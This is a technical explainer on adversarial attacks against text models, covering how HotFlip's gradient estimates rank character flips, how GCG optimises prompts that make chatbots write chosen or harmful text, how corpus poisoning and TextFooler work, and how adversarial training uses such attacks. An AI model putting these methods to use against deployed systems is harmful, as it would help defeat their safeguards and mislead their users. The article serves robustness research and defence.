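# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on text models, and what their difference means for adversarial training

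## White-box and black-box attacks on text, and what adversarial training is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In text, the alteration can be a single letter. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network that reads text character by character to sort news items into four classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The network classified an item reporting that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, which a human reader would take for a typo, made the network classify the item as Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

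HotFlip, the method that found this letter, is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's parameters to compute gradients. A black-box attack cannot compute the model's gradients, so it works from the model's outputs or without any information from the model. The HotFlip paper and a follow-up on machine translation, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), reported that white-box attacks were much stronger than black-box attacks, and that models trained on white-box examples resisted attack better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still uses HotFlip as its white-box attack, alongside simple string edits.

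### Loss, gradients and text as numbers

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a given input. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the loss as $J(x, y)$, where $x$ is the text and $y$ is the correct answer. For classification they use the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For the Soweto item that probability was 57%, so the loss was about 0.56, using natural logarithms. After the edit the probability was at most 5%, so the loss was at least 3.0.

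For each number that enters the calculation, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number grew a little. Training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker with the same access can keep the parameters fixed, take the gradient with respect to the input, and look for changes to the input that raise the loss.

For this to work, the text must be represented as numbers. The usual first step is to turn each character or word into a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every entry in the alphabet or vocabulary. The slot for that character or word holds a 1, and all the others hold 0. For words this list can be very long, and Zettlemoyer's *Word Embeddings* gives 500,000 slots as an example. The network then converts each one-hot vector into an embedding, a much shorter list of real numbers that it learns during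 training (Dive into Deep Learning's *Word Embedding (word2vec)* defines word embedding as mapping words to vectors of real numbers). The news classifier used 25 numbers per character. In one-hot form, changing "d" to "P" means moving a 1 from one slot to another, and the gradient gives a first-order estimate of how that move would change the loss, without having to test the change.

### What the attacker can see

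*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks on text into four groups by what the attacker can get from the target model.

| Access | What the attacker gets | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameters (white-box) | Architecture, parameters, internal states | Compute the gradient of the loss for any input |
| Output scores (black-box) | A probability for each class or token | Try an edit and keep it if the correct answer loses probability |
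| Final output only (black-box) | The predicted label or the generated text | Try edits until the output changes, with little sign of how close each one came |
| No feedback (black-box) | Nothing | Edit at random, paraphrase, or add distracting sentences |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the top three rows of this scheme almost unchanged for attacks on large language models. An attacker who can't access the target's gradients can also use another model's. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers, describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on the same data, builds adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. This counts as black-box because the target's parameters stay hidden.

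Three of the four rows share the name "black-box", but their attackers differ greatly in strength. In the HotFlip experiments, the black-box attacker changed random characters to any other character in the alphabet and queried the classifier with the results. In part of the translation study, it picked at random among four kinds of edit. Both attackers essentially generate random typos. An optimiser that uses the model's scores from each trial to guide the next is also a black-box attack. Zang and colleagues cite one that needs more than 2,000 queries (runs of the target model on a candidate input) on average to produce a single adversarial example. The margin by which white-box attacks beat black-box attacks therefore means little unless one knows which black-box attack was used.

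### Why text is unlike an image

Research on adversarial examples developed largely around images, where the attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts. A common rule is that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as its example of a simple threat model. Changes that small are hard to see, and because pixel values are more or less continuous, the attacker can take a short step in the direction of the gradient, recompute the gradient, and repeat.

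Text is discrete, with no intermediate letter between "d" and "P", for example. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so a text attack can use it only to estimate the effect of replacing one character or word with another. The attack also has to choose among an enormous number of combinations. If an attacker may swap ten words in a 100-word review, and each word has five acceptable synonyms, there are more than $10^{20}$ possible reviews. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) notes that the set of allowed edits typically grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can check them all. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also calls optimisation over discrete tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads) a central difficulty of attacking text.

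The other difficulty is that editing a text can change its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, and even a small edit can change the right answer. If an attacker changes "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie" and the sentiment classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right and the attack has found no weakness.

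Attackers therefore work under rules that are supposed to keep the correct answer fixed. For single-character changes, both HotFlip and the translation study accept a change only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary. Without this rule, an attacker could change German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) and count "naked" as a translation error, even though it would be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested their news items on crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones.

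Attacks that replace whole words are harder. HotFlip's word-level attack required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it did not replace common function words. Under those rules it found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. Looser rules raise the success rate but produce worse examples. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler, a widely used black-box attack that swaps in synonyms, had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules until human judges mostly agreed that the edits preserved meaning, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

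Attacks on large language models often don't have to follow these rules. An attacker who wants a chatbot to produce harmful instructions has no original sentence to stay close to, because the model should refuse the request however it is worded. Rando and colleagues note that researchers in this area almost always let the attacker write anything, which makes attacks and defences hard to compare.

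### Measuring damage and effort

The basic measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. For a classifier, the goal is a wrong label, which a program can check. For a chatbot, the goal is a harmful answer, which researchers commonly ask another language model to judge, and that model can make mistakes.

An attack's low success rate may mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack was poor. Ivgi and Berant define robust accuracy as the share of examples on which the model answers correctly and no allowed edit changes the answer. Since they cannot try every edit, they run two different attacks on each example, allow 2,000 runs of the model, and treat the result as an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

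Translation has no single right answer, so the measure there is one of degree. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced in 2002, compares a machine's output with one or more human reference translations. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference. No word earns credit more often than it appears there, so an output of "the" seven times over gains little. The formula is

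$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right)$$

where $p_n$ is the share of matching runs of length $n$ and BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Even good translations rarely come near the top, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence: a human translator in the original tests scored 0.2571 against two references. What matters after an attack is the drop. A lower score means more damage.

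BLEU doesn't measure how serious an error is. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe how Facebook's translation system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. "Fish bicycle" would have scored just as badly but harmed nobody. This is one reason they also test attacks with a specific aim, such as removing a chosen word from the translation.

These figures mean little without the budget, which is the limit on the attacker's edits, queries or computing time. The French-to-English system in the same study scored 37.54 on clean text. A white-box attack that made one edit in every word lowered the score to 5.36, and random scrambling, which used no knowledge of the model, lowered it to 4.75. The scrambling was allowed to change each word far more (the study calls it an extreme case), so these two scores alone don't show that gradients are worthless.

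Query counts are also an incomplete measure of the work an attack takes, because a white-box attack must compute gradients and sort through them as well. To remove a chosen word from the translation of a French sentence, the white-box attack changed 1.9 characters on average and made about 2,300 queries, while the random attack changed 7.7 characters and made 8,900 queries, but the two took about equally long to run. Attacks that use gradients can also need many queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a gradient-guided attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens, which comes to 256,000 queries.

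### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, in the hope that it will stop falling for them. The standard mathematical statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images. Adapted to text, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

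Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $S(x)$ is the set of texts the rules allow an attacker to make from $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the original texts, whereas this formula minimizes the average loss after an attacker has replaced each text with the version in $S(x)$ that has the highest loss.

Computing the inner maximum means finding the most damaging text in $S(x)$ for each training example, and finding it again whenever the parameters change, because an edit that raised the loss before may no longer do so. If training could drive this worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed edit would fool the model, whether the attacker found it with gradients or by trying random typos. But this guarantee covers only the edits in $S(x)$, and it holds only if training finds the true maximum. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial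 Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the inner problem is NP-hard even for images, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

In practice, adversarial training approximates the maximum with an ordinary attack, called the inner adversary. For images, Mądry and colleagues used an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient methods were not missing much worse examples. Their best model for handwritten digits kept over 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their model for small colour photographs kept 46%. Text attacks cannot take small steps, so this evidence does not simply carry over to text.

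In adversarial training on text, one can attack a finished model once, add the resulting examples to the data and retrain, or one can generate fresh examples at every training step. Ivgi and Berant compare the two approaches. The second takes more compute, but its examples adapt as the model changes. HotFlip uses a quicker attack in training than in testing, and describes the test attack as strictly stronger. Others perturb the embeddings, making continuous changes to the model's internal word vectors. This avoids the discreteness problem, but the result may not correspond to any text a person could type. With all these methods, the model learns to resist the attack used in training, and a low loss against a weak attack is not evidence of a low worst-case loss.

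This supports using white-box attacks as inner adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that a white-box attack approximates the worst case for a given model and input, so it can expose weaknesses that black-box heuristics may miss, and training on it can repair them. Both parts of this argument can be tested. We can measure how much stronger white-box attacks on text are than competent black-box attacks with the same budget. We can also test whether training on white-box examples makes a model more resilient, and to which attacks, because a model may learn to withstand HotFlip and still fail against scrambled words or a reworded request. Resistance to attacks that were absent from training is called robustness transfer.

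## How a gradient ranks every possible edit at once

An attacker who wants to change one character of a text has to pick a position and a new character. The direct method is to run the model on every possible altered text and see which change raises the loss most. HotFlip estimates the answer from a single gradient. The estimate is easy to derive and saves very many model runs, but it is often wrong, and many later attacks use it only to shortlist changes.

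### Estimating a single flip

HotFlip's basic edit is the flip, which replaces one character with another. Ebrahimi and colleagues write a flip from $a$ to $b$ as a vector $v$ that is as long as $x$, the one-hot form of the whole text. At the position of the flipped character, $v$ has $-1$ in slot $a$ and $+1$ in slot $b$. It has zeros everywhere else, so the altered text is $x + v$.

For any smooth function, a small step changes the value by roughly the gradient multiplied by the step. Write $G_j(b)$ for the gradient entry that belongs to character $b$ at position $j$. For a flip at that position, the change in the loss is then

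$$J(x + v, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; G_j(b) - G_j(a)$$

The flip vector has only two nonzero entries, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the current one. If the entry is $-0.5$ for the current character and 0 for the new one, the flip is estimated to raise the loss by 0.5.

The gradient has an entry even for a character that isn't in the text. At every position, the input has a slot for each character of the alphabet, with a 0 in the slot of every character that isn't at that position. The network uses each 0 in its calculation like any other number, so the gradient includes the rate at which the loss would change if that 0 began to grow. One gradient therefore contains the estimates for all possible flips.

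A forward pass runs the model on the text to compute the loss. A backward pass then works back through the same calculation to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every input number. The attacker then subtracts pairs of gradient entries, discards flips that the rules forbid (such as those that produce a real word), and picks the remaining flip with the largest difference.

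### Insertions, deletions and swaps

The same formula covers other edits, because HotFlip treats them as chains of flips. The one-hot layout reserves a fixed number of positions for each word and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol. To turn "past" into "pas!t", one flips the "t" to "!" and the padding after it to "t". To turn "actor" into "actr", one flips the "o" to "r" and the old "r" to padding. For an insertion of character $b$ at position $j$, the estimate is

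$$\big[G_j(b) - G_j(s_j)\big] + \sum_{k=j+1}^{n}\big[G_k(s_{k-1}) - G_k(s_k)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of positions in the word and $s_k$ is the character that stood at position $k$ before the insertion. The first bracket is the flip to the new character, and the sum covers the characters that each move one place to the right. In a deletion they move the other way. The 2018 translation study added swaps of neighbouring characters, each of which is a pair of flips.

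A long chain of flips adds up many differences, so it could get a high score through its length alone. Deleting the first letter of "lowered", for instance, takes seven flips. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing each score by the length of the edit's vector, which is $\sqrt{2N}$ for a chain of $N$ flips, or about 1.41 for a single flip and 3.74 for the deletion in "lowered". The correction may not matter much, since Ebrahimi and colleagues tried two versions of it on translation and found that neither made much difference. When the news-classifier attack could use any of the three kinds of edit, it used flips about 80% of the time, and deletions twice as often as insertions.

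### The same estimate with embeddings

Later papers usually write the estimate in terms of embeddings. Most models look up each token's embedding in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. However, looking up row $i$ gives the same result as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector with its 1 in slot $i$, and the multiplication does have a gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), a method for finding texts that activate a chosen internal feature of a language model, explains this equivalence.

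Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the old and the new token, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. By the chain rule, the one-hot gradient entry for $b$ is the dot product $e_b \cdot g$. The first-order estimate then becomes

$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

which is the new vector minus the old one, multiplied by the gradient.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two numbers, and that $e_a = (0.6,\, 0.8)$, $e_b = (-0.4,\, -0.2)$ and $g = (0.5,\, -1.0)$. The step from $a$ to $b$ is $(-1, -1)$, and the estimate is $(-1)(0.5) + (-1)(-1.0) = +0.5$. A third character, with the embedding $e_c = (0.8,\, 0.5)$, is much closer to $a$. The step from $a$ to $c$ is $(0.2,\, -0.3)$, and the estimate is $0.1 + 0.3 = +0.4$. An attacker who uses only the estimate will pick $b$.

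Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, scored whole vocabularies this way, using one dot product per token. They report that this took less computation than a single forward pass for every model they attacked. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, computes all the dot products as one matrix multiplication. It also drops the old token from the formula, since $e_a \cdot g$ is the same for every replacement at a given position and doesn't affect their order.

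The estimate has uses besides attacks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose words to replace in a model's written reasoning, so that a rival who trains a "student" model on that reasoning gets a worse student. It applies HotFlip's formula to the student's test loss.

### How many model runs this saves

In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, each character can become any of 69 others, so there are $200 \times 69 = 13{,}800$ possible flips. Finding the best one without gradients takes 13,800 forward passes, one for each flip. Gradients let an attacker estimate the effect of every flip with one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so ranking all the flips takes roughly as much compute as testing three of them.

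The gradient ranking reduces computation more when the vocabulary is larger. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single-token replacements, and ranking them still takes only one forward pass and one backward pass. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that without the approximation an attacker would have to run a forward pass for every possible swap.

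These ratios compare HotFlip with an attacker who tries every flip, which few black-box attackers do. A black-box attacker could test 50 well-chosen flips out of the 13,800 and find one that is good enough. Running the model on all 13,800 flips also gives exact results, while HotFlip's two passes give only estimates. The gradient therefore saves a great deal of work in ranking all the edits, but how much this helps in an attack depends on how good the ranking is and whether the attacker needs a full ranking.

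### Searching for several edits

An attacker often needs more than one edit, but the first edit changes the text, so the gradient computed before it is out of date for the second. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

In a **one-shot** attack, the attacker uses one gradient to rank all the edits, then makes many of them at the same time. HotFlip does this during training, taking the top-ranked flips from the whole text. The translation study instead takes the best edit for each word separately, which avoids sorting all the gradient values in the text. Either way, the attack misses any interaction between edits, so two flips that each look harmful may partly cancel each other out.

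A **greedy** attack makes the best edit, runs the model forward and backward on the edited text, and uses the new gradient to pick the next edit. It never undoes an edit, so a poor early choice stays in the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy search to remove chosen words from translations, changing up to 20% of the characters.

**Beam search** reduces the risk of a poor early choice by keeping several partly edited texts at once. With a beam width of 10, the attacker starts each round with 10 texts, computes a gradient for each, ranks the possible next edits across all 10, and keeps the 10 best results. HotFlip used this width on the news classifier and allowed edits to 10% of the characters. Greedy search was less effective on that classifier, especially at making it confident in its wrong answer.

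For that 200-character text, the costs are as follows.

| Search | Passes with gradients | Forward passes if the attacker computes every loss exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 forward, 1 backward | 13,800 |
| Greedy, 20 edits | 20 forward, 20 backward | 276,000 |
| Beam width 10, 20 edits | about 200 forward, 200 backward | about 2,760,000 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate that, with beam width $b$, $r$ edits, text length $L$ and alphabet size $|V|$, the gradient method needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes, while the exact method needs on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes. The actual numbers are slightly lower than those in the table because the first round starts from only the original text.

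Beam search needs a score for comparing texts that have reached the same number of edits by different routes. HotFlip adds up the estimates along the route. For three edits, the score is

$$D_1 + D_2 + D_3$$

where $D_k$ is the first-order estimate for the $k$-th edit, taken from a gradient on the text as the earlier edits have left it. Every term is an estimate, so the errors pile up as the route gets longer. If $x_2$ is the text after two edits, the translation study replaced this score with $J(x_2) + D_3$, the true loss at that point plus an estimate for the third edit only. The true loss costs nothing extra, because the attacker has to run the model on $x_2$ anyway to get the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the new score worked better.

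### Aiming the attack at a particular word

The derivation holds whatever the loss measures, so an attacker who wants a more specific result than a wrong answer can change the loss and keep the rest of the method.

The translation study targets single words in two ways. To remove a word $t$ from the translation, the attacker maximizes $J(x, y_t)$, the loss on that word alone. The gradient then ranks edits by how much they affect $t$, regardless of their effect on the rest of the output. To replace $t$ with a new word $t'$, the attacker maximizes $-J(x, y_{t'})$, which makes $t'$ as probable as possible. In one German example, the attacker inserted two letters into the name "Auguste", and the English sentence stayed the same except that the woman's name became "Rutgers". In another, changes to the word "Psychotherapeut" made the system call a man a "psychopath" instead of a therapist. The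 man also builds violins, which the system translated as "wizard maker" before the attack and "brick maker" after it.

Wallace and colleagues used the method to look for a short string of tokens that would cause the same error when placed in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so the estimate for each replacement reflected its effect on the whole batch. They used this procedure on classifiers, on systems that answer questions about a passage, and on a language model, and had to change only the loss function. For one task, they averaged the gradients of two models to optimise a single string against both.

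For chatbots, the usual loss is minus the log-probability of the text the attacker wants the model to write. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used this loss to find prompts that look like gibberish but make open models such as LLaMA-2 write a sentence chosen in advance. Most of their target texts were harmless, like the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles.

Computing the gradient requires the loss to be a smooth function of the input, and some systems contain steps that break this. A translation system usually keeps several partial translations and drops the weaker ones as it goes, and in the ordinary design gradients can't pass through this selection. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore computed their gradients on a version that always takes the most probable next word. They also attacked this simpler version when they compared white-box and black-box attacks. But in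 their tests of adversarially trained models, the system under attack kept four partial translations, so the white-box attacker was working from a slightly different system than the one being scored.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate as at the starting point. This is nearly true over a short distance, but a flip moves a whole 1 from one slot to another, which is far enough for the slope to change a lot.

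The made-up example from before shows what this can do. The gradient was $(0.5, -1.0)$, the step from $a$ to $b$ was $(-1, -1)$, and the estimate was $+0.5$. Now suppose that the loss has a curvature of $-0.8$ in each of the two directions, meaning that the slope falls by 0.8 for every unit the input rises. The next term of the Taylor series takes this into account:

$$\Delta J = g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{T} H v = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-0.8 - 0.8\right) = -0.3$$

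Here $v$ is the step and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which in this example has $-0.8$ twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The flip predicted to raise the loss by 0.5 lowers it by 0.3. The character $c$, which ranked second, is a much better choice for the attacker because its step is shorter.

| Flip | Step | First-order estimate | Effect of curvature | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
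| $a \to b$ | $(-1.0, -1.0)$ | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| $a \to c$ | $(0.2, -0.3)$ | +0.4 | −0.05 | +0.35 |

An attacker working on images could take a tenth of the step towards $b$. The estimated change would then be $+0.05$ and the true change $+0.042$, which is close enough for the attacker to compute a new gradient from there and continue. Text usually has no character a tenth of the way from $a$ to $b$.

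There is some evidence that a single edit can move a real model's representation of a word a long way. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined the news classifier's internal representations of words after it had processed their characters but before it processed the sentence. For some altered words, the original was no longer among the five nearest neighbours. The nearest words to "pas!t" included "pasture" and "pastor", and those to "taln", altered from "talk", included "tall" and "tale". A word-level model would have treated all these misspellings as the same unknown word, whereas a character-level model computes a separate representation for each, which a single-character edit can place close to an unrelated word. This makes character-level models easy to attack, but it also means that the gradient's estimate, taken at the original text, has to hold over a long distance.

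Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimate on German-to-English translation. For each sentence in the test set, they made the flip with the best estimate in every word at once, then compared the true rise in the loss with the sum of the estimates. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The true changes also varied more widely than the estimates, which the researchers attributed to the bias of a straight-line approximation. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits.

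The 0.61 correlation supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it compares whole sentences, while an attack has to compare flips within the same sentence. Longer sentences get more flips and so more terms in both sums, which alone could produce some correlation even if the estimate were poor at distinguishing between flips. The test also included only the flips the gradient ranked highest, so it doesn't show how many damaging flips were ranked low.

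In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared the true ranking of token swaps with the ranking estimated from the gradient. They attacked dense retrievers, which are search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query. The swap with the highest estimate was the best one only 9% of the time, but the best swap was among the top ten by estimate 58% of the time. In a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, ten tokens picked at random would include the best one about 0.03% of the time. The gradient therefore greatly narrows the search, though an attacker who takes the top-ranked swap will usually miss the best one. Cardoso and colleagues also found the estimate noisy in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

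### Shortlisting by gradient and deciding by exact loss

If the best edit is often near the top of the ranking but seldom first, an attack can run the model on the top few edits and compare the results. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) does this for translation, because the first-order approximation is imperfect. It takes the 50 tokens with the best estimates at each position, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the one with the best true loss. Wallace and colleagues did something similar in 2019, using the estimate to propose tokens and the actual loss to choose among the texts in their beam. In the example above, testing both $b$ and $c$ would take two forward passes and show that $c$ is the better choice.

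Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to large language models. It starts with a prompt of fixed length, often 20 tokens. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors of the prompt, with one forward and one backward pass.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
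3. Draw a batch of candidates. Each candidate is the current prompt with one token replaced by a random choice from the list for its position.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The attacker lowers the loss here to make a particular text more probable. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiments, both $k$ and the batch size were 256. The lists then contain $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ replacements, out of roughly 640,000 possible with LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Within a list, the token ranked first is no more likely to be selected than the token ranked 256th. The method therefore uses the gradient to exclude about 99% of the replacements, but not to choose among the rest.

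Most of the computation is now in forward passes again. The 256,000 queries that Nasr and colleagues count for GCG all test candidates, while the attack computes only 500 gradients, one per step. Cherepanova and Zou used 256 candidates over 1,000 steps, which gives the same total. They needed roughly 100 GPU hours for each set of 200 target sentences, or about half a GPU hour per prompt. The original HotFlip needed far fewer passes, with around 200 forward and 200 backward for a beam search with 20 edits. Still, testing every replacement at each of GCG's 500 steps would take about 320 million forward passes, so the shortlist reduces the number by a factor of more than 1,000.

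An attack's success also depends on how it uses its exact evaluations. The attack that Su and colleagues call HotFlip is a later variant that picks one position at random and tests the 150 best-ranked tokens there. Their own version instead tests the top five tokens at each of the passage's 30 positions. If none of these improves the loss, the next step tries the tokens ranked sixth to tenth, so the search doesn't repeat failed tests. Both versions use the same kind of gradient and make 150 tests per step, but on one retriever the new version's success rate was 15 to 17 percentage points higher. Since the search alone can make this much difference, a gap between a gradient attack and a black-box attack may also come partly from the search.

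### Relaxing the choice of token

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) also avoids the long jump between tokens. At each position, its attack assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary rather than choosing one, then adjusts these probabilities in small steps, much as an image attack adjusts pixels.

The attack stores a matrix $\Theta$ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. A function called softmax turns each row into probabilities $\pi_i$ that add up to 1. The model can't read a probability distribution as text, but it can read a mixture of embeddings:

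$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j\, e(j)$$

If one token has probability 1, the mixture is that token's embedding. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, it is the point halfway between their embeddings, which corresponds to no real token. The mixture changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so the loss does too.

A mixture can fool a model without any real text near it doing so. To keep the mixtures close to real tokens, Guo and colleagues sample them from a distribution called the Gumbel-softmax:

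$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}$$

Here the $g_{i,j}$ are random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution (they are unrelated to the gradient $g$ above), and $T$ is a temperature. The random numbers make different tokens get the largest weight in different samples, in proportion to their probabilities. A low temperature pushes each sample towards a single token, while a higher one gives smoother mixtures, which make the gradients easier to follow but the inputs less like text.

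The attack starts with nearly all the weight on the original text. It then draws 10 samples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to $\Theta$, takes a small step, and repeats this 100 times. Each text therefore requires forward and backward passes through the model for 1,000 sampled inputs. The attack then draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the model gets wrong. It has to test real texts because a low loss on mixtures doesn't guarantee that any given real text will fool the model. The error comes mainly from this final conversion of mixtures into tokens, whereas HotFlip's linear estimate can go wrong at every edit.

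Working with smooth quantities also lets the attacker build the rules into the loss. Guo and colleagues add one penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability and another for text whose meaning drifts from the original, measured by comparing a language model's internal representations of the two texts. Each gradient step then balances damage against fluency and similarity, whereas HotFlip can only discard forbidden edits from its list. Because the penalties are not strict limits, the resulting text can still break the rules. In one of their examples, the attack changed "There isn't a fair representation" to "There isn also a fair representation", which arguably reverses the meaning.

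The method takes about 20 seconds per text, which Guo and colleagues describe as on par with black-box attacks such as BERT-Attack. Each step is slower because the gradient has to pass through the attacked model, the language model and the similarity model, but the method needs fewer steps. It can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. Its matrix is also large, with 10 million numbers for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, even though the finished attack may change only a few words.

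A further complication is that the model may split the attack's text into different tokens from the ones the attack chose. For example, the attack might choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model may split "juicy" into "juic" and "y" when it reads the word as ordinary text. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely spoiled an attack. They measured all their results after converting the tokens to text and back.

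Relaxation isn't always better. Wallace and colleagues also searched for their triggers with projected gradient descent, a continuous method, and found that the linear estimate converged faster.

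## How black-box attacks search without gradients

A black-box attacker can learn what an edit does only by running the model on the edited text. A 200-character text has 13,800 possible flips, and testing them all usually takes too many queries, so the attacker has to decide which ones to try. The simplest attacks choose at random. Better ones choose using knowledge of the language or the results of earlier queries.

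### Random edits

The weakest attacks make no queries. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, damaged the input of translation systems without looking at the output. They swapped two neighbouring letters in each word ("noise" becomes "nosie"), shuffled a word's letters with or without keeping the first and last in place, or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"). They also collected real spelling mistakes from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, and misspelled every word for which they had a recorded mistake. This affected about 40% of words in the German test set.

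This was enough to ruin the translations. Nematus, a popular translation toolkit, scored 34.22 BLEU from German to English on clean text, 10.68 with the real mistakes, 3.39 with the letter swaps and 0.61 with one keyboard typo per word. But these attacks edit a large share of the words, because an attacker who gets no feedback can't tell which edits harm the translation. If the attacker could change only two or three characters, most random typos would be wasted.

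The black-box baseline in the HotFlip paper, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call Key\*, adds feedback by querying the classifier with its random character changes. The benefit of checking is easy to calculate. If an attacker tests $n$ flips drawn at random from $N$ and keeps the best, that flip's average rank among all $N$ is

$$\frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

With 50 queries and 13,800 possible flips, the best flip tried ranks about 271st on average, which is in the top 2%. Reaching an average rank of 10 would take about 1,380 queries. Random testing therefore finds a fairly good edit quickly but takes much longer to find one of the best. If one flip in 50 changes the label, the attacker needs about 50 queries on average, and a gradient would help little. Random testing has little chance of success on a small budget if only one flip in 5,000 changes the label.

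### Deleting words to find the important ones

TextFooler, the synonym attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, spends its first queries on finding out where to edit. It needs the model's probabilities as well as its final labels. For a text $X$ with the correct label $Y$, it deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and computes

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

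where $F_Y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If a review is positive with probability 0.90, and 0.60 once "wonderful" is gone, the importance of "wonderful" is 0.30. When a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability.

The attack then goes through the list in order, skipping function words such as "the". For each word, it takes up to 50 close neighbours from a set of embeddings designed for finding synonyms. It discards those that have a different part of speech or that, according to a separate similarity model, change the sentence's meaning too much. It then queries the target with the rest. If any candidates change the label, the attack picks the one of these closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves to the next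 word.

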